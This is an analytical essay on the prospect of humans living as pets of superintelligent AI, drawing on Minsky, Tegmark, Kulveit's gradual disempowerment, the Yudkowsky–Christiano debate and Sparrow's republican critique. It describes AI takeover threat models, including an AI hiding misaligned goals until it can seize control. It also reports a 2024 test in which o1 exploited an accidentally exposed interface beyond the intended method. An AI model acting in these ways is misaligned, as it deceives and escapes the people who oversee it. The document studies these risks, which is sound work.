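# Living as the pets of superintelligent AI, and how public opinion about such a future may change

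## What would it mean for humans to be kept as pets by AI?

If humans became the pets of artificial intelligence, they would survive and live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. Machines far more capable than any person would run the economy, the state and the infrastructure, and would look after people roughly as a household looks after its cat. Computer scientists have made this comparison since at least 1970, at first as a dark joke. More recently, it has also been used to describe an outcome that some people would consider fairly lucky.

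Suppose a woman lives in a town under such an arrangement. She gets food, housing and medicine without having to work for them, and she has friends and a garden. One spring the machines close the road to the coast and start building something across the valley that hums at night. When she asks what it is, they give her a polite answer that is true as far as it goes, but she understands it about as well as a cat in a carrier understands why its owners are moving house. Nobody else in town understands it either. She can complain, and the machines may take her complaint into account, but all the townspeople together could not stop the work. The work does no harm, and a year later her life is, if anything, slightly better.

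The machines in this scenario are superintelligences, hypothetical AIs that far exceed human ability in almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because skill at chess gives it no advantage in science, engineering, planning or persuasion, the abilities people use to gain and keep power.

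In the pet scenario, humans live well in the care of AI systems that they cannot understand and that hold all decisive power. This means that whenever the AI and the humans want different things, the AI's choice stands. The AI does not have to use this power often, just as an owner who lets a cat roam all day can still decide to keep it inside.

The word "pet" suggests an animal that its owner buys, neuters, and often loves, but the definition used here requires none of this. An AI could look after people because its designers gave it that goal, without feeling anything like fondness for them or claiming to own them. Whether it would limit human births or move people from place to place depends on the version of the scenario.

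### Four features in one word

A house cat survives, is treated well, depends on its owner and does not understand what its owner is doing. Cats usually meet all four conditions together, but humans living with AI could meet some without the others. An argument that one condition would hold therefore does not show that the other three would.

Survival means that humanity continues. Good treatment means that people's lives go well in ordinary terms, with health, safety, comfort, company and something to do. Dependence means that people rely on the AI for their welfare and have no other way to secure it. Incomprehension means that humans have a lasting inability to understand an AI's plans, reasons or aims, even when these are explained. A dog, for example, could not understand a mortgage however it was explained. Being kept in the dark by a secretive government does not count, because citizens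 could understand its plans if a document leaked.

Humans could survive alongside AI without being its pets, much as wildlife survives next to a motorway. Machines might take over the cities and the mines but have no use for a highland valley where a few thousand farmers feed themselves. The farmers would know that the machines were after metal. The machines would give them no help, and would take their fields if ore turned up beneath them.

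AIs could treat humans well without humanity surviving, as in the future called "descendants", one of twelve that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised the twelve for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark co-founded. In "descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people view the machines with something like a parent's pride. If the last human generation also provided for itself and understood exactly what was going on, good treatment would be the only one of the four features left.

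People can depend on machines that are neither kind nor mysterious. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, listed systems that already risked complete breakdown if someone disconnected their computers: the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail, and food distribution. Those computers had no feelings toward anyone, and a competent technician could have explained a failure, but people would still have starved if food distribution had stopped for good.

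Humans could also fail to understand an AI without being like pets in any other way. In Tegmark's "conquerors" scenario, as Conn summarises it, an AI decides that humans are a threat or a waste of resources and gets rid of them by a method they do not understand.

The pet scenario requires all four features together, but most of the futures people argue about have only some of them. Livestock survive as a species and depend on farmers, but are often not treated well. A population might understand its AI rulers quite well and still be unable to resist them. Critics of the pet scenario also object to different features. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, objects to the power behind the dependence, and argues that kind treatment does not remove it.

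### Minsky, Shannon and the housecats

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Darrach had gone to the Stanford Research Institute to see Shakey, a wheeled robot that could find a ramp, push it against a platform and roll up it to shove a block off the top. He then wrote about what larger machines might do. Experts told him that economic planners would gradually give computers nearly complete control of the national economy, that the Department of Defense might let them direct military policy, and that diplomats would in time defer to their predictions. Minsky rejected the idea that people could just pull the plug if something went wrong, saying that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off the country's food supply.

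Minsky told Darrach that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance". He then added the famous line, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

All four features are present in those few paragraphs. Humans first become dependent by delegating to the machines, with no attack and, as Darrach put it, no "question of computer malice". They also lose their understanding of the machines, since Darrach warned that future computers might be far too complex to keep track of. Their survival is at the machines' discretion, and good treatment is a matter of luck. Darrach plainly counted this outcome as a disaster, even if humans were kept as pets, since he goes on in the next paragraph to discuss what would follow "even if no such catastrophe were to occur".

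The exact words may not be reliable, because they come from a magazine reporter's record of a conversation, and Darrach was not a careful reporter. He misspelt the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald", and veterans of the Shakey project later thought that he had got carried away. He also reports Minsky predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, which colleagues found wishful even then (many of them said fifteen). *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, published in American Heritage, reports a different version of the joke, in which Minsky claims that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". Neither version is a considered forecast. Both treat being a pet as the better end of a bad range of outcomes, though only Darrach's suggests that humans might get it.

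Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made a remark that people often mention alongside Minsky's, though it concerned something else. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, an interview published in *Omni* magazine, Liversidge (1987) asked him whether robots would ever be complex enough to be friends of people. Shannon thought so, though not soon, and said he could very easily imagine being friends with one himself. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and he could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

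On its face this is a claim about relative ability, made in a conversation about friendship. Shannon did not mention owners, control or care. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* interprets the line as being about companionship, mutual love and loyalty, which fits Liversidge's question but goes well beyond Shannon's answer. Another sentence from the interview, "I am rooting for machines", can sound like an endorsement of the pet scenario when it is attached to the remark about dogs, but Shannon said it earlier, about chess computers. On the subject of machines replacing people, he told Liversidge that he did not know. According to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on a 1989 visit to him, he doubted that machines would take over. Shannon therefore expected the gap in ability that the pet scenario requires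 but was sceptical that humans would lose control.

A more recent version compares humans to cats. It appeared in a comment on an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. The commenter described two futures that might be tolerable. In one, humans live like housecats among much more powerful creatures whose doings make no sense to them, and are mostly well cared for. In the other, some people enhance themselves to various higher levels, on the condition that the higher they go, the more firmly they must be committed to the good of those below. Unenhanced humans would still be like housecats in that future. The commenter found it hard to imagine a world after advanced AI in which ordinary humans were anything more, and thought even this outcome would be difficult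 to reach and that humans were more likely to go extinct, like the dodo.

Minsky's joke had become a modest hope. The description was almost the same, but the speaker had a different alternative in mind. Much of the disagreement about the pet scenario comes from people comparing it with different alternatives.

### Neighbouring futures

Six of Tegmark's twelve scenarios are closely relevant to the pet scenario. The table follows Conn's one-line summaries. A "cyborg" is a human–machine hybrid, and an "upload" is a human mind running on a computer.

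| Scenario | Who holds decisive power | Whether humans know it | How humans live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper | An omnipotent AI | Apparently, since they lament their fate | The AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI that runs society and enforces strict rules | Yes, everybody does | Under close control, which most people think a good thing |
| Protector god | An almost all-knowing, all-powerful AI | Many doubt that the AI exists | Happily, with a feeling that they control their own destiny |
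| Enslaved god | The humans who confine the AI | Left open | Amid enormous wealth and technology, for good or ill as the controllers choose |
| Gatekeeper | An AI, on one matter: no one may build another superintelligence | Left open | With many helper robots slightly less intelligent than people, and with technological progress blocked for ever |
| Egalitarian utopia | No ruler mentioned | Left open | In peace with cyborgs and uploads, with a guaranteed income and no property |

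The benevolent dictator scenario comes closest to the pet scenario, except that people could in principle fully understand the reasons for the dictator's rules. The protector god scenario has the same distribution of power, but the AI hides it. Humans would be pets without knowing it, and would sincerely deny it if asked.

A zookeeper AI has the same power over humans as a pet owner AI, yet the humans it keeps are miserable. "Good treatment" can be measured by what the keeper provides or by what the kept think of it. A benevolent AI that acts for the good of the humans concerned, whether or not they agree about what that is, might score highly on the first measure and badly on the second. The pet scenario as usually imagined makes the substantial assumption that the two measures agree.

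The other three scenarios help show what does not count as being a pet. In the enslaved god scenario, humans may be unable to follow the AI's reasoning and still be in charge, so incomprehension does not by itself make them pets, though it may make staying in charge harder. The gatekeeper permanently takes one decision away from humanity and interferes as little as it can with the rest, which looks more like a single restriction than ownership. The egalitarian utopia offers security and leisure without an AI master, so it might also satisfy people who like the pet scenario for its comforts. The same scenarios later became the basis of a survey of which futures people want.

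### Likely, preferred, acceptable

Someone who says that humans will end up as pets, and that this is fine, is making a prediction and at least one other claim, since "fine" could mean that people would prefer this future, that it would be morally acceptable, or both. Whether the future is likely depends on what AI systems would do and for how long. Whether people would prefer it depends on the alternative. Life as a pet has obvious attractions compared with extinction, but few compared with a future that has the same medicine and humans still in charge. Whether it would be acceptable depends on whether it would be right to bring such a future about, or to settle for it, given what people are owed.

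In practice, the three do not always go together. The housecat commenter thought the outcome improbable but tolerable. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are about people who live in luxury among vastly superior machines, and a reader can finish one wishing to move there but convinced that no such place will ever exist.

Moving from one answer to another requires an extra premise, which is usually what people dispute. One example is the step from "likely" to "acceptable". If the only alternatives were worse, accepting life as a pet might be sensible, but that would not make the situation just, in the same way that a kidnapping is still wrong even though the hostage is right to obey the gunman.

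People's preference for an arrangement does not by itself make it acceptable, though this inference is more tempting because what people want for themselves usually counts for a great deal. Most people living under Tegmark's benevolent dictator approve of it. Their approval makes the dictatorship acceptable only if a majority can settle the matter for the minority who object, and if approval counts in full even when the ruler helped to produce it. Sparrow would reject outright the claim that the dictatorship is acceptable. People can also think an arrangement is fair without wanting it, as voters may when their candidate loses a properly run election.

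What people want also affects which future is likely. Until AI systems hold decisive power, people can help determine the outcome by voting, making laws, choosing what to buy and refusing to build AI, but after that their wishes matter only as much as the AI allows.

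## Would powerful AI systems keep humans alive and well, and for how long?

The value of a comfortable life under AI depends partly on how secure it is, just as a flat for life is a better offer than the same flat if the landlord can take it back tomorrow. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the AI systems stop looking after people, the care has about a 45 per cent chance of lasting through the 80-year life of a child born at the start. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, that rises to about 92 per cent. Two people who disagree about whether they would accept life as a pet may just be making different assumptions about how likely the care is to last.

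### Two routes into the scenario

One way humans could become pets is through an AI takeover. An AI system whose goals differ from its developers' hides the difference until it is strong enough, then seizes control too quickly for anyone to stop it. Most stories of this kind end with human extinction, but they end with humans as pets if the AI's goals, though mainly about other things, happen to give human welfare some small weight.

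Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone seizing power, even if every AI involved did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments now serve people fairly well largely because they cannot run without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP. People spend their wages on what they want, so firms have to make those things to earn that money.

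This circle breaks once AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments will outcompete one that waits for a manager's approval, so managers who would rather keep humans in charge will lose business. People also stop learning skills that machines are about to take over, which makes them less able to compete. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

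After that, people live on investments or government payments. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but AI systems make most economic decisions. Almost all activity could go into building computers and running calculations that no human understands. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and housing, though entertainment may be almost free. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm. The pet scenario is relative disempowerment with good treatment, and it would become absolute disempowerment if the care failed.

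AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens, even if elections continue. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police, which gives citizens some hold over them. A state that taxes AI profits would resemble today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can keep the army and the elite loyal without paying much attention to anyone else. Automated forces might fire on a crowd in cases where human soldiers would refuse, and automated surveillance might prevent the crowd from gathering. If AI also drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need an AI to tell them what the law is.

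A government could respond by taxing the machines and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people whose only income is a state payment can get ahead only by campaigning for a bigger one. He expects that many would become something like full-time activists, and that governments would find it convenient to reduce the activists' power.

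Wiblin objected that humans would own the AIs, so humans would receive the profits. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep a small share forever. The precedent is also fairly mild, since by his account the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms.

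People would have AI advisers to warn them about all this, and Duvenaud called that the biggest reason for hope. But he worries that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as with the First World War, and that governments may not allow citizens to have AIs that would help them organise against the government. The process could also stop early. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that technical progress continues without interruption. Workers and citizens would keep some of their leverage if progress stalled while machines still needed human partners.

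### How much would humans cost?

Once AI systems hold power, by either route, the case for expecting them to spare humans often starts from how little this would cost. Earth is a small target for the Sun's light. It blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius of about 6,370 km. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, about 149.6 million km, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

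πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6,370 ÷ 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a two-billionth of its energy. Some supporters of rapid AI development conclude that superintelligences would leave Earth alone.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with about $170 billion. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to $77 of Arnault's fortune, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 unless he wants to, even though he can afford it. Likewise, an AI with no interest in humans would do slightly better at everything else it wanted by capturing the sunlight that would otherwise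 reach Earth.

Another hope is that humans could earn their sunlight by working. This relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country takes 26 hours and the other takes 50. If the first makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, the times fall to 25 and 45 hours. But this calculation compares trading only with not trading, and not with taking the other country's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not guaranteed to cover the cost of their hay.

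Yudkowsky's argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight rather than settling for a few gigawatts. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1 as evidence of where AI is heading. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden text, but the server had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a management interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the text. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems produces this sort of persistence, and that companies will keep building more persistent systems because they are more profitable. The test shows a model going well outside the expected method to finish a task, but it doesn't show a model seeking more resources afterward, which a Dyson sphere would require.

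He says explicitly that his reply rebuts only the claim that the size of the solar system protects people from an AI that does not care about them. It leaves open what an AI that did care would do. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted to keep them alive could spare that much energy even in a much smaller solar system.

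### Would a little kindness be enough?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks powerful AI systems would quite likely care a little about humans. In an exchange with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, he defined kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weaker agents get what they want. He put humanity's figure at well over a millionth. Humans kill cows when it serves some purpose, but most people would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain, and many care a little about what the cows want. The table shows what such shares would amount to if an AI's resources were the whole output of the Sun, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

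| Share spent on humans | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| One millionth | About 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| One billionth | About twice the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| One trillionth | About 1/450 of Earth's sunlight, but still 480 times the power of all human bodies |

If the AI devoted a billionth of its resources to humans, it could leave Earth as it is. With only a trillionth, it could not leave Earth's sunlight untouched, and people would have to live more compactly, perhaps indoors under lamps or as digital copies. Christiano put the threshold at roughly the same level, saying that he did not think humans had to die at all if the share was a billionth.

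Christiano's argument that AI would reach such levels of kindness starts with humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. Humans have some kindness, so it would be odd to feel sure that AI will have a million times less. A mind with many different preferences has many chances to include a kind preference, and acting on it would hardly hold an AI back. Developers also train AI on human writing and reward it for treating people well. Christiano conceded that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its training kept punishing kindness. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

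*Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, offers a related reason for optimism by comparing AI systems to dogs. Breeders removed aggressive dogs over thousands of years, and AI companies similarly rush to correct chatbots that harm their users. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose view the article disputes, expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour selfish systems. Even if the comparison is right about today's AI, it depends on the breeder staying in control. In the pet scenario, humans no longer control which AIs come next, so selection by humans might explain why the first such AI was kind but not why its successors would be.

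Soares's main objection was that there are many ways to care about someone, and most of them go wrong. An AI might grant people's wishes and let all but the most careful ruin themselves. It might fulfil a baby's preferences without ever letting the baby grow up. He also doubted that humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy every fish's preferences if he could, but he would rather spend it on helping the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano replied that if ordinary people wanted to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated the help, they would try something else.

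The fish example also raises a problem for the pet scenario, because an AI that wanted pets might not want humans as they are. People who liked wolves' company eventually bred them into dogs such as pugs. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably edit it first, much as conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could. Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange with Christiano, thought an AI might grow fond of an idealised version of a human that suited it better than real people do. A population bred or redesigned to please its keeper could be healthy, safe and content, but the people who had accepted the offer might not recognise their descendants.

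During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards Christiano. He allowed that there might be at least a one in a thousand chance of an AI keeping existing humans and warping them in some direction, though this is not the future Christiano had in mind. He and Yudkowsky have since written, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. All these probabilities are judgements about how minds that do not yet exist would turn out, not calculations from data, and people who know the subject well differ enormously.

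### An acre of land

If the AIs start out kind and like humans as they are, Duvenaud thinks life could be good for a long time. Goods and services would become very cheap, and people would enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy kept doubling in size. Trouble would come once the economy had doubled enough times to make land or energy scarce again.

Duvenaud described to 80,000 Hours a group of perhaps ten or a hundred people living in great comfort on one acre. The same land, energy and sunlight could run perhaps millions of digital minds, which might be more sympathetic than the humans and, by the standards of the time, morally better. In his scenario, the government or others in the economy would start to see the humans as "criminally decadent", and culture would change as much as prices. He pointed out that people already accept a mild version of this when they defend property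 taxes on the grounds that the taxes push older owners out of large houses that younger families could use.

An AI that gave equal weight to every mind's welfare might replace humans out of concern for welfare rather than cruelty, because millions of happy digital minds would count for more than a hundred happy people. To keep caring for humans, an AI would therefore need a bias towards them, or at least towards keeping promises to them.

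Wiblin doubted that anyone would bother. By then, he said, there would surely be an agreement giving humans some part of Earth, and the machines could expand into space, where nearly all the resources are. The sunlight figures partly support him. The Sun's output is about 2.2 billion times what Earth receives, a difference of about 31 doublings. A machine economy that had used up all of Earth's sunlight and then doubled its energy use every 20 years would reach the Sun's limit in about 620 years. If it doubled every year, it would take 31 years. Expanding into space would postpone the shortage, and reaching other stars might postpone it further. But when the shortage came, taking Earth would add almost nothing to the energy of whoever owned everything else.

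Duvenaud responded by asking who would be making the deal. He compared humans to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government that valued monkeys could protect the forest. If the city grows one household at a time, someone living beside the last patch of trees will eventually have children and want more room. The share of the solar system's energy that reaches Earth is trivial to an owner of the whole system, but a small machine-run business next to a human settlement might double its land by taking the settlement. Wiblin's calculation assumes that a single owner, or a group acting as one, decides what happens to Earth.

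Wiblin thought that such a group would probably form, because the powers dividing up space would need an agreement to avoid fighting over it. They might build an AI to enforce the agreement and let every party inspect it beforehand. Duvenaud agreed that coordination would become easier, but he worried that human influence would shrink as the ability to make binding agreements grew. In his view, humans would get a share only if they still had influence when the parties settled the terms. A world authority strong enough to protect that share could also lock in a bad arrangement permanently.

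Even if the promise were kept, it would probably come with limits on births. A guaranteed income for every human becomes more expensive with each child, and a population that grew by 1 per cent a year would be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand years. Wiblin and Duvenaud agreed that unlimited reproduction would be unsustainable, so even in the most secure version of the arrangement, the keepers may decide how many humans there are.

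### What each side has to assume

For care to last, an AI's concern for humans must survive as the AI changes itself and builds successors, and must apply to people roughly as they are. The caring AI must also be dominant or backed by an enforceable agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if that concern is missing or misdirected in almost every AI that current methods might produce, and at least one such AI expands without limit. Duvenaud's argument could still hold if many AIs are kind, but only if competition continues until resources run short, with no binding settlement before then.

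Nobody has tested any of these premises, and a direct test would require a superintelligence. The available evidence is indirect, such as how humans treat animals, how a 2024 model behaved in a security test, and oil states' continued reliance on human soldiers. The early steps of gradual disempowerment are easier to check. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Those figures could show people losing their leverage while they still had some, but not how the machines would treat people afterwards.

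## Could people be free under a benevolent AI they cannot understand?

Some political philosophers would call humans unfree even if an AI always kept them safe and comfortable and rarely interfered with them, because the AI could change how it treats them at any time and nobody could stop it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to Minsky's joke about pets. He concludes that researchers who hope to make superintelligence friendly are working on the wrong problem, since people who live at the mercy of a friendly machine are its slaves.

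### A kind master is still a master

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from republicanism, a tradition in political theory that goes back to ancient Rome. Its best-known living defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. Roman writers treated the slave as the model of an unfree person, and Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that slaves stayed unfree however much latitude their masters gave them. A slave with an easy-going master might spend whole days as he pleased, but only until the master changed his mind. Elsewhere Pettit compares this to a horse whose rider lets it wander but stays in the saddle.

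Pettit's word for this relationship is domination. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, one party dominates another to the extent that it has:

1. a capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices the other could make.

Being able to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices is enough to dominate them, even if nobody uses the ability. Interference is arbitrary when it depends only on the will of whoever interferes, so that nothing forces them to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. Interference can be arbitrary in this sense without being random or foolish. Domination also comes in degrees, because it may cover some choices and not others. An employer may be able to change a worker's shifts at will but have no say over her religion.

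An easy-going slave owner dominates his slaves even if he leaves them alone. A democratic state interferes with its citizens when it taxes them, but it does not dominate them if they can challenge the tax and vote the government out.

In the pet scenario, the AI meets all three conditions. It could interfere with people's choices whenever it liked, no court or army could make it take their objections seriously, and its power reaches nearly everything they might choose to do. This remains true if the AI is kind. As Sparrow puts it, "The pets of kind owners are still pets." A kind AI listens to complaints because it wants to, but on Pettit's account people are free only if it has to listen.

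Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a published reply, sets out Sparrow's reasoning as a series of premises. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence would be able to do that.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

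Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Citizens who do not dominate one another can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow notes that an AI is unlikely to have eyes, and that staring into its security cameras would not reassure anyone that it saw them as equals. He expects people to pander to the AI, as dogs and cats do to their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react.

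This part of the case is weaker than the three conditions. An AI that flattery could not sway would give people no reason to flatter it. The test also relies on people judging their own position accurately. People in Tegmark's protector god scenario would pass it easily because many of them doubt that their AI exists, yet by the three conditions they are as unfree as anyone else in the AI's power.

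### The freedom of a pet left alone

If freedom means non-interference, many of these pets are free. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) gives the best-known account of this idea, which it calls negative liberty. People are free in this sense to the extent that nobody prevents them from doing what they want. On this view, a cat whose owner never shuts the door is as free as a stray. People in the town with the closed coast road have lost the freedom to drive to the sea, but they are no less free because the AI could close the other roads, as long as it doesn't.

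Sparrow thinks the popularity of negative liberty helps explain why people write so much about making AI friendly and so little about its power. He also suspects self-interest, since technology investors fund some of the organisations that study friendly AI. He may be right about the self-interest, but that does not show which account of freedom is better.

The two accounts often agree in practice. A moody master will probably interfere with his slave sooner or later, so a defender of negative liberty can also say that the slave can expect less freedom. On either account, even a small yearly chance that an AI's care will fail adds up to a serious threat over a lifetime. The accounts disagree about whether people are free under an AI that could interfere but certainly never will.

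*Digital Domination* (2025) defends the republican view with the example of a slave whose generally kind master never interferes but could do so at any moment. Most people feel that this slave is unfree. But in real life, a kind master could go bankrupt and sell his slaves, or die and leave them to a cruel son. Those risks are hard to put completely out of mind, so people may be reacting partly to the danger rather than to the master's power.

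A third view comes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit is responding. Kolodny is sympathetic to republicanism but thinks the wrong that republicans have identified is subordination, meaning that one person ranks below another, rather than a loss of freedom. On this view, the townspeople could have all the freedom they need and still have something to object to. Since nobody feels demeaned by the weather, however powerful it is, it would then matter whether an AI can be someone's superior at all.

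Pettit prefers the old word "independency" to "independence" because he means not depending on another's will, not self-sufficiency. A farmer depends on rain without having a master. Relying on machines for food is therefore not domination in itself, though it may make a life worse in other ways.

### Attempts to make kindness enough

One objection to Sparrow is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was good for people. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. Suppose an AI bans mountaineering because climbers keep dying. It may be right about what keeps them alive, but the climbers think the risk is worth taking, and their opinion does not affect the decision. Pettit treats such paternalism as a clear example of domination, because whoever interferes acts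 on their own view of the other person's interests and dismisses that person's view.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) notes that any form of government limits individual freedom. Republican theorists accept that governments interfere, but object to governments that citizens cannot check.

Perhaps people could decide what they want and leave the AI to carry it out, as a civil service carries out a parliament's decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, but he argues that a government must do more than listen and give reasons. It must also lose when citizens find its reasons unconvincing, and their final check is the ability to overthrow it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, people could not make it keep following their decisions.

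The proposal must also specify whose decisions the AI would carry out. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), an AI that faithfully pursues human goals will produce bad outcomes if those humans are thoughtless or malicious, and a small group with a near-monopoly on such systems could have more power than any present technology gives anyone. Under such a group, most people would have human masters. If every citizen had an equal say and the AI could not disobey, people would escape domination, but they would also no longer be pets.

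The hardest objection for Sparrow is that developers might build an AI that could never want to harm people. He admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. If the AI could want to harm people but never will, he thinks they are still unfree, because it could harm them if it wanted to. If its design makes the desire impossible, he allows that people might still be free, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also wonders whether a machine with hardwired desires would be a genuine agent.

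Luck replies that most people are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them being agents. That seems right. Sparrow's doubt about whether a hardwired machine would be an agent also would not help him much, because if it were not an agent, it would have no will for people to be subject to.

Sparrow's other, more serious worry about hardwiring is that a machine with a fixed idea of human interests may come to disagree with humans about what those interests are. People in 2150 could be living by a definition of harm that a company wrote in 2030, and the hardwiring that made the machine safe would stop them from correcting that definition.

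Sparrow's standard may also imply that everyone is already unfree. A citizen's neighbours could imprison her tomorrow if enough of them agreed and the police and judges joined in, so if the mere capacity to interfere makes people unfree, she is unfree already. Republican theorists can reply that thousands of people would have to coordinate and could check one another, whereas a single AI needs nobody's help. If that reply is right, it matters a great deal whether one AI is in charge or many that might refuse to cooperate.

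### Domination for the right reasons

Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to be pets, but wants them to recognise the prospect as "threat rather than promise". He does not describe the circumstances, though an obvious candidate is a choice between life as a pet and extinction. He also says that the benefits would have to be spectacular to be worth the loss of freedom.

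Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. Luck himself is more cautious. He agrees with Sparrow that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this must be bad, because he rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free.

Luck asks readers to compare two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humans create technologies that make them rich and decadent, and they decide to protect their luxury by attacking every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, although it dominates people. He says people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible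 while a ruler can still interfere when it is right to do so.

The example supports a power to stop people doing terrible things to others, but not a power to run their waterworks or ban them from mountaineering. An AI with only the first power would be more like Tegmark's gatekeeper than a pet owner.

Luck's other comparison is with parents. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing parents' uncontrolled power over their children would damage care and intimacy, which matter more. She still wants parents to dominate their children as little as they can. Luck grants that children differ from adults in important ways. Parents also answer to courts and neighbours, and they expect their power to end when their children grow up, which the humans in the pet scenario never do.

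Some philosophers would call "domination for the right reasons" a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), theorists disagree about the definition but tend to agree that domination is an unjust kind of unconstrained power. Luck could avoid this problem by choosing a different word. It would be harder for people to know whether they had the right sort of ruler. Luck says he is not especially confident that a friendly AI would be one, and people living under it would have to judge a mind whose reasoning they could not understand.

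### Acts, reasons and aims

Sparrow's argument requires only a great difference in power. A dictator of average intelligence with an invincible army would dominate people just as thoroughly. The AI's intelligence matters because it explains why nobody could take its power away. Being unable to understand the AI is a separate difficulty, since people need some grasp of a decision to challenge it.

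They might fail to understand an AI in three ways, and each leaves them with different grounds for complaint.

| What people cannot do | Everyday example | What they can still object to |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's acts | A beginner cannot guess a chess program's next move | A bad result, or reasons that do not stand up afterwards |
| Follow its reasons | A grandmaster cannot see the point of the move even after an explanation | A record of failing to achieve its known aim |
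| Grasp its aims | A cat watches its owners fill in a tax return | Only the effects on themselves |

People can fail to understand an AI's aims and still predict what it will do. A cat knows nothing about its owners' aims but may predict dinner to the minute. Similarly, people living under an AI might see the same trains and deliveries every week and have no idea what the arrangement was for.

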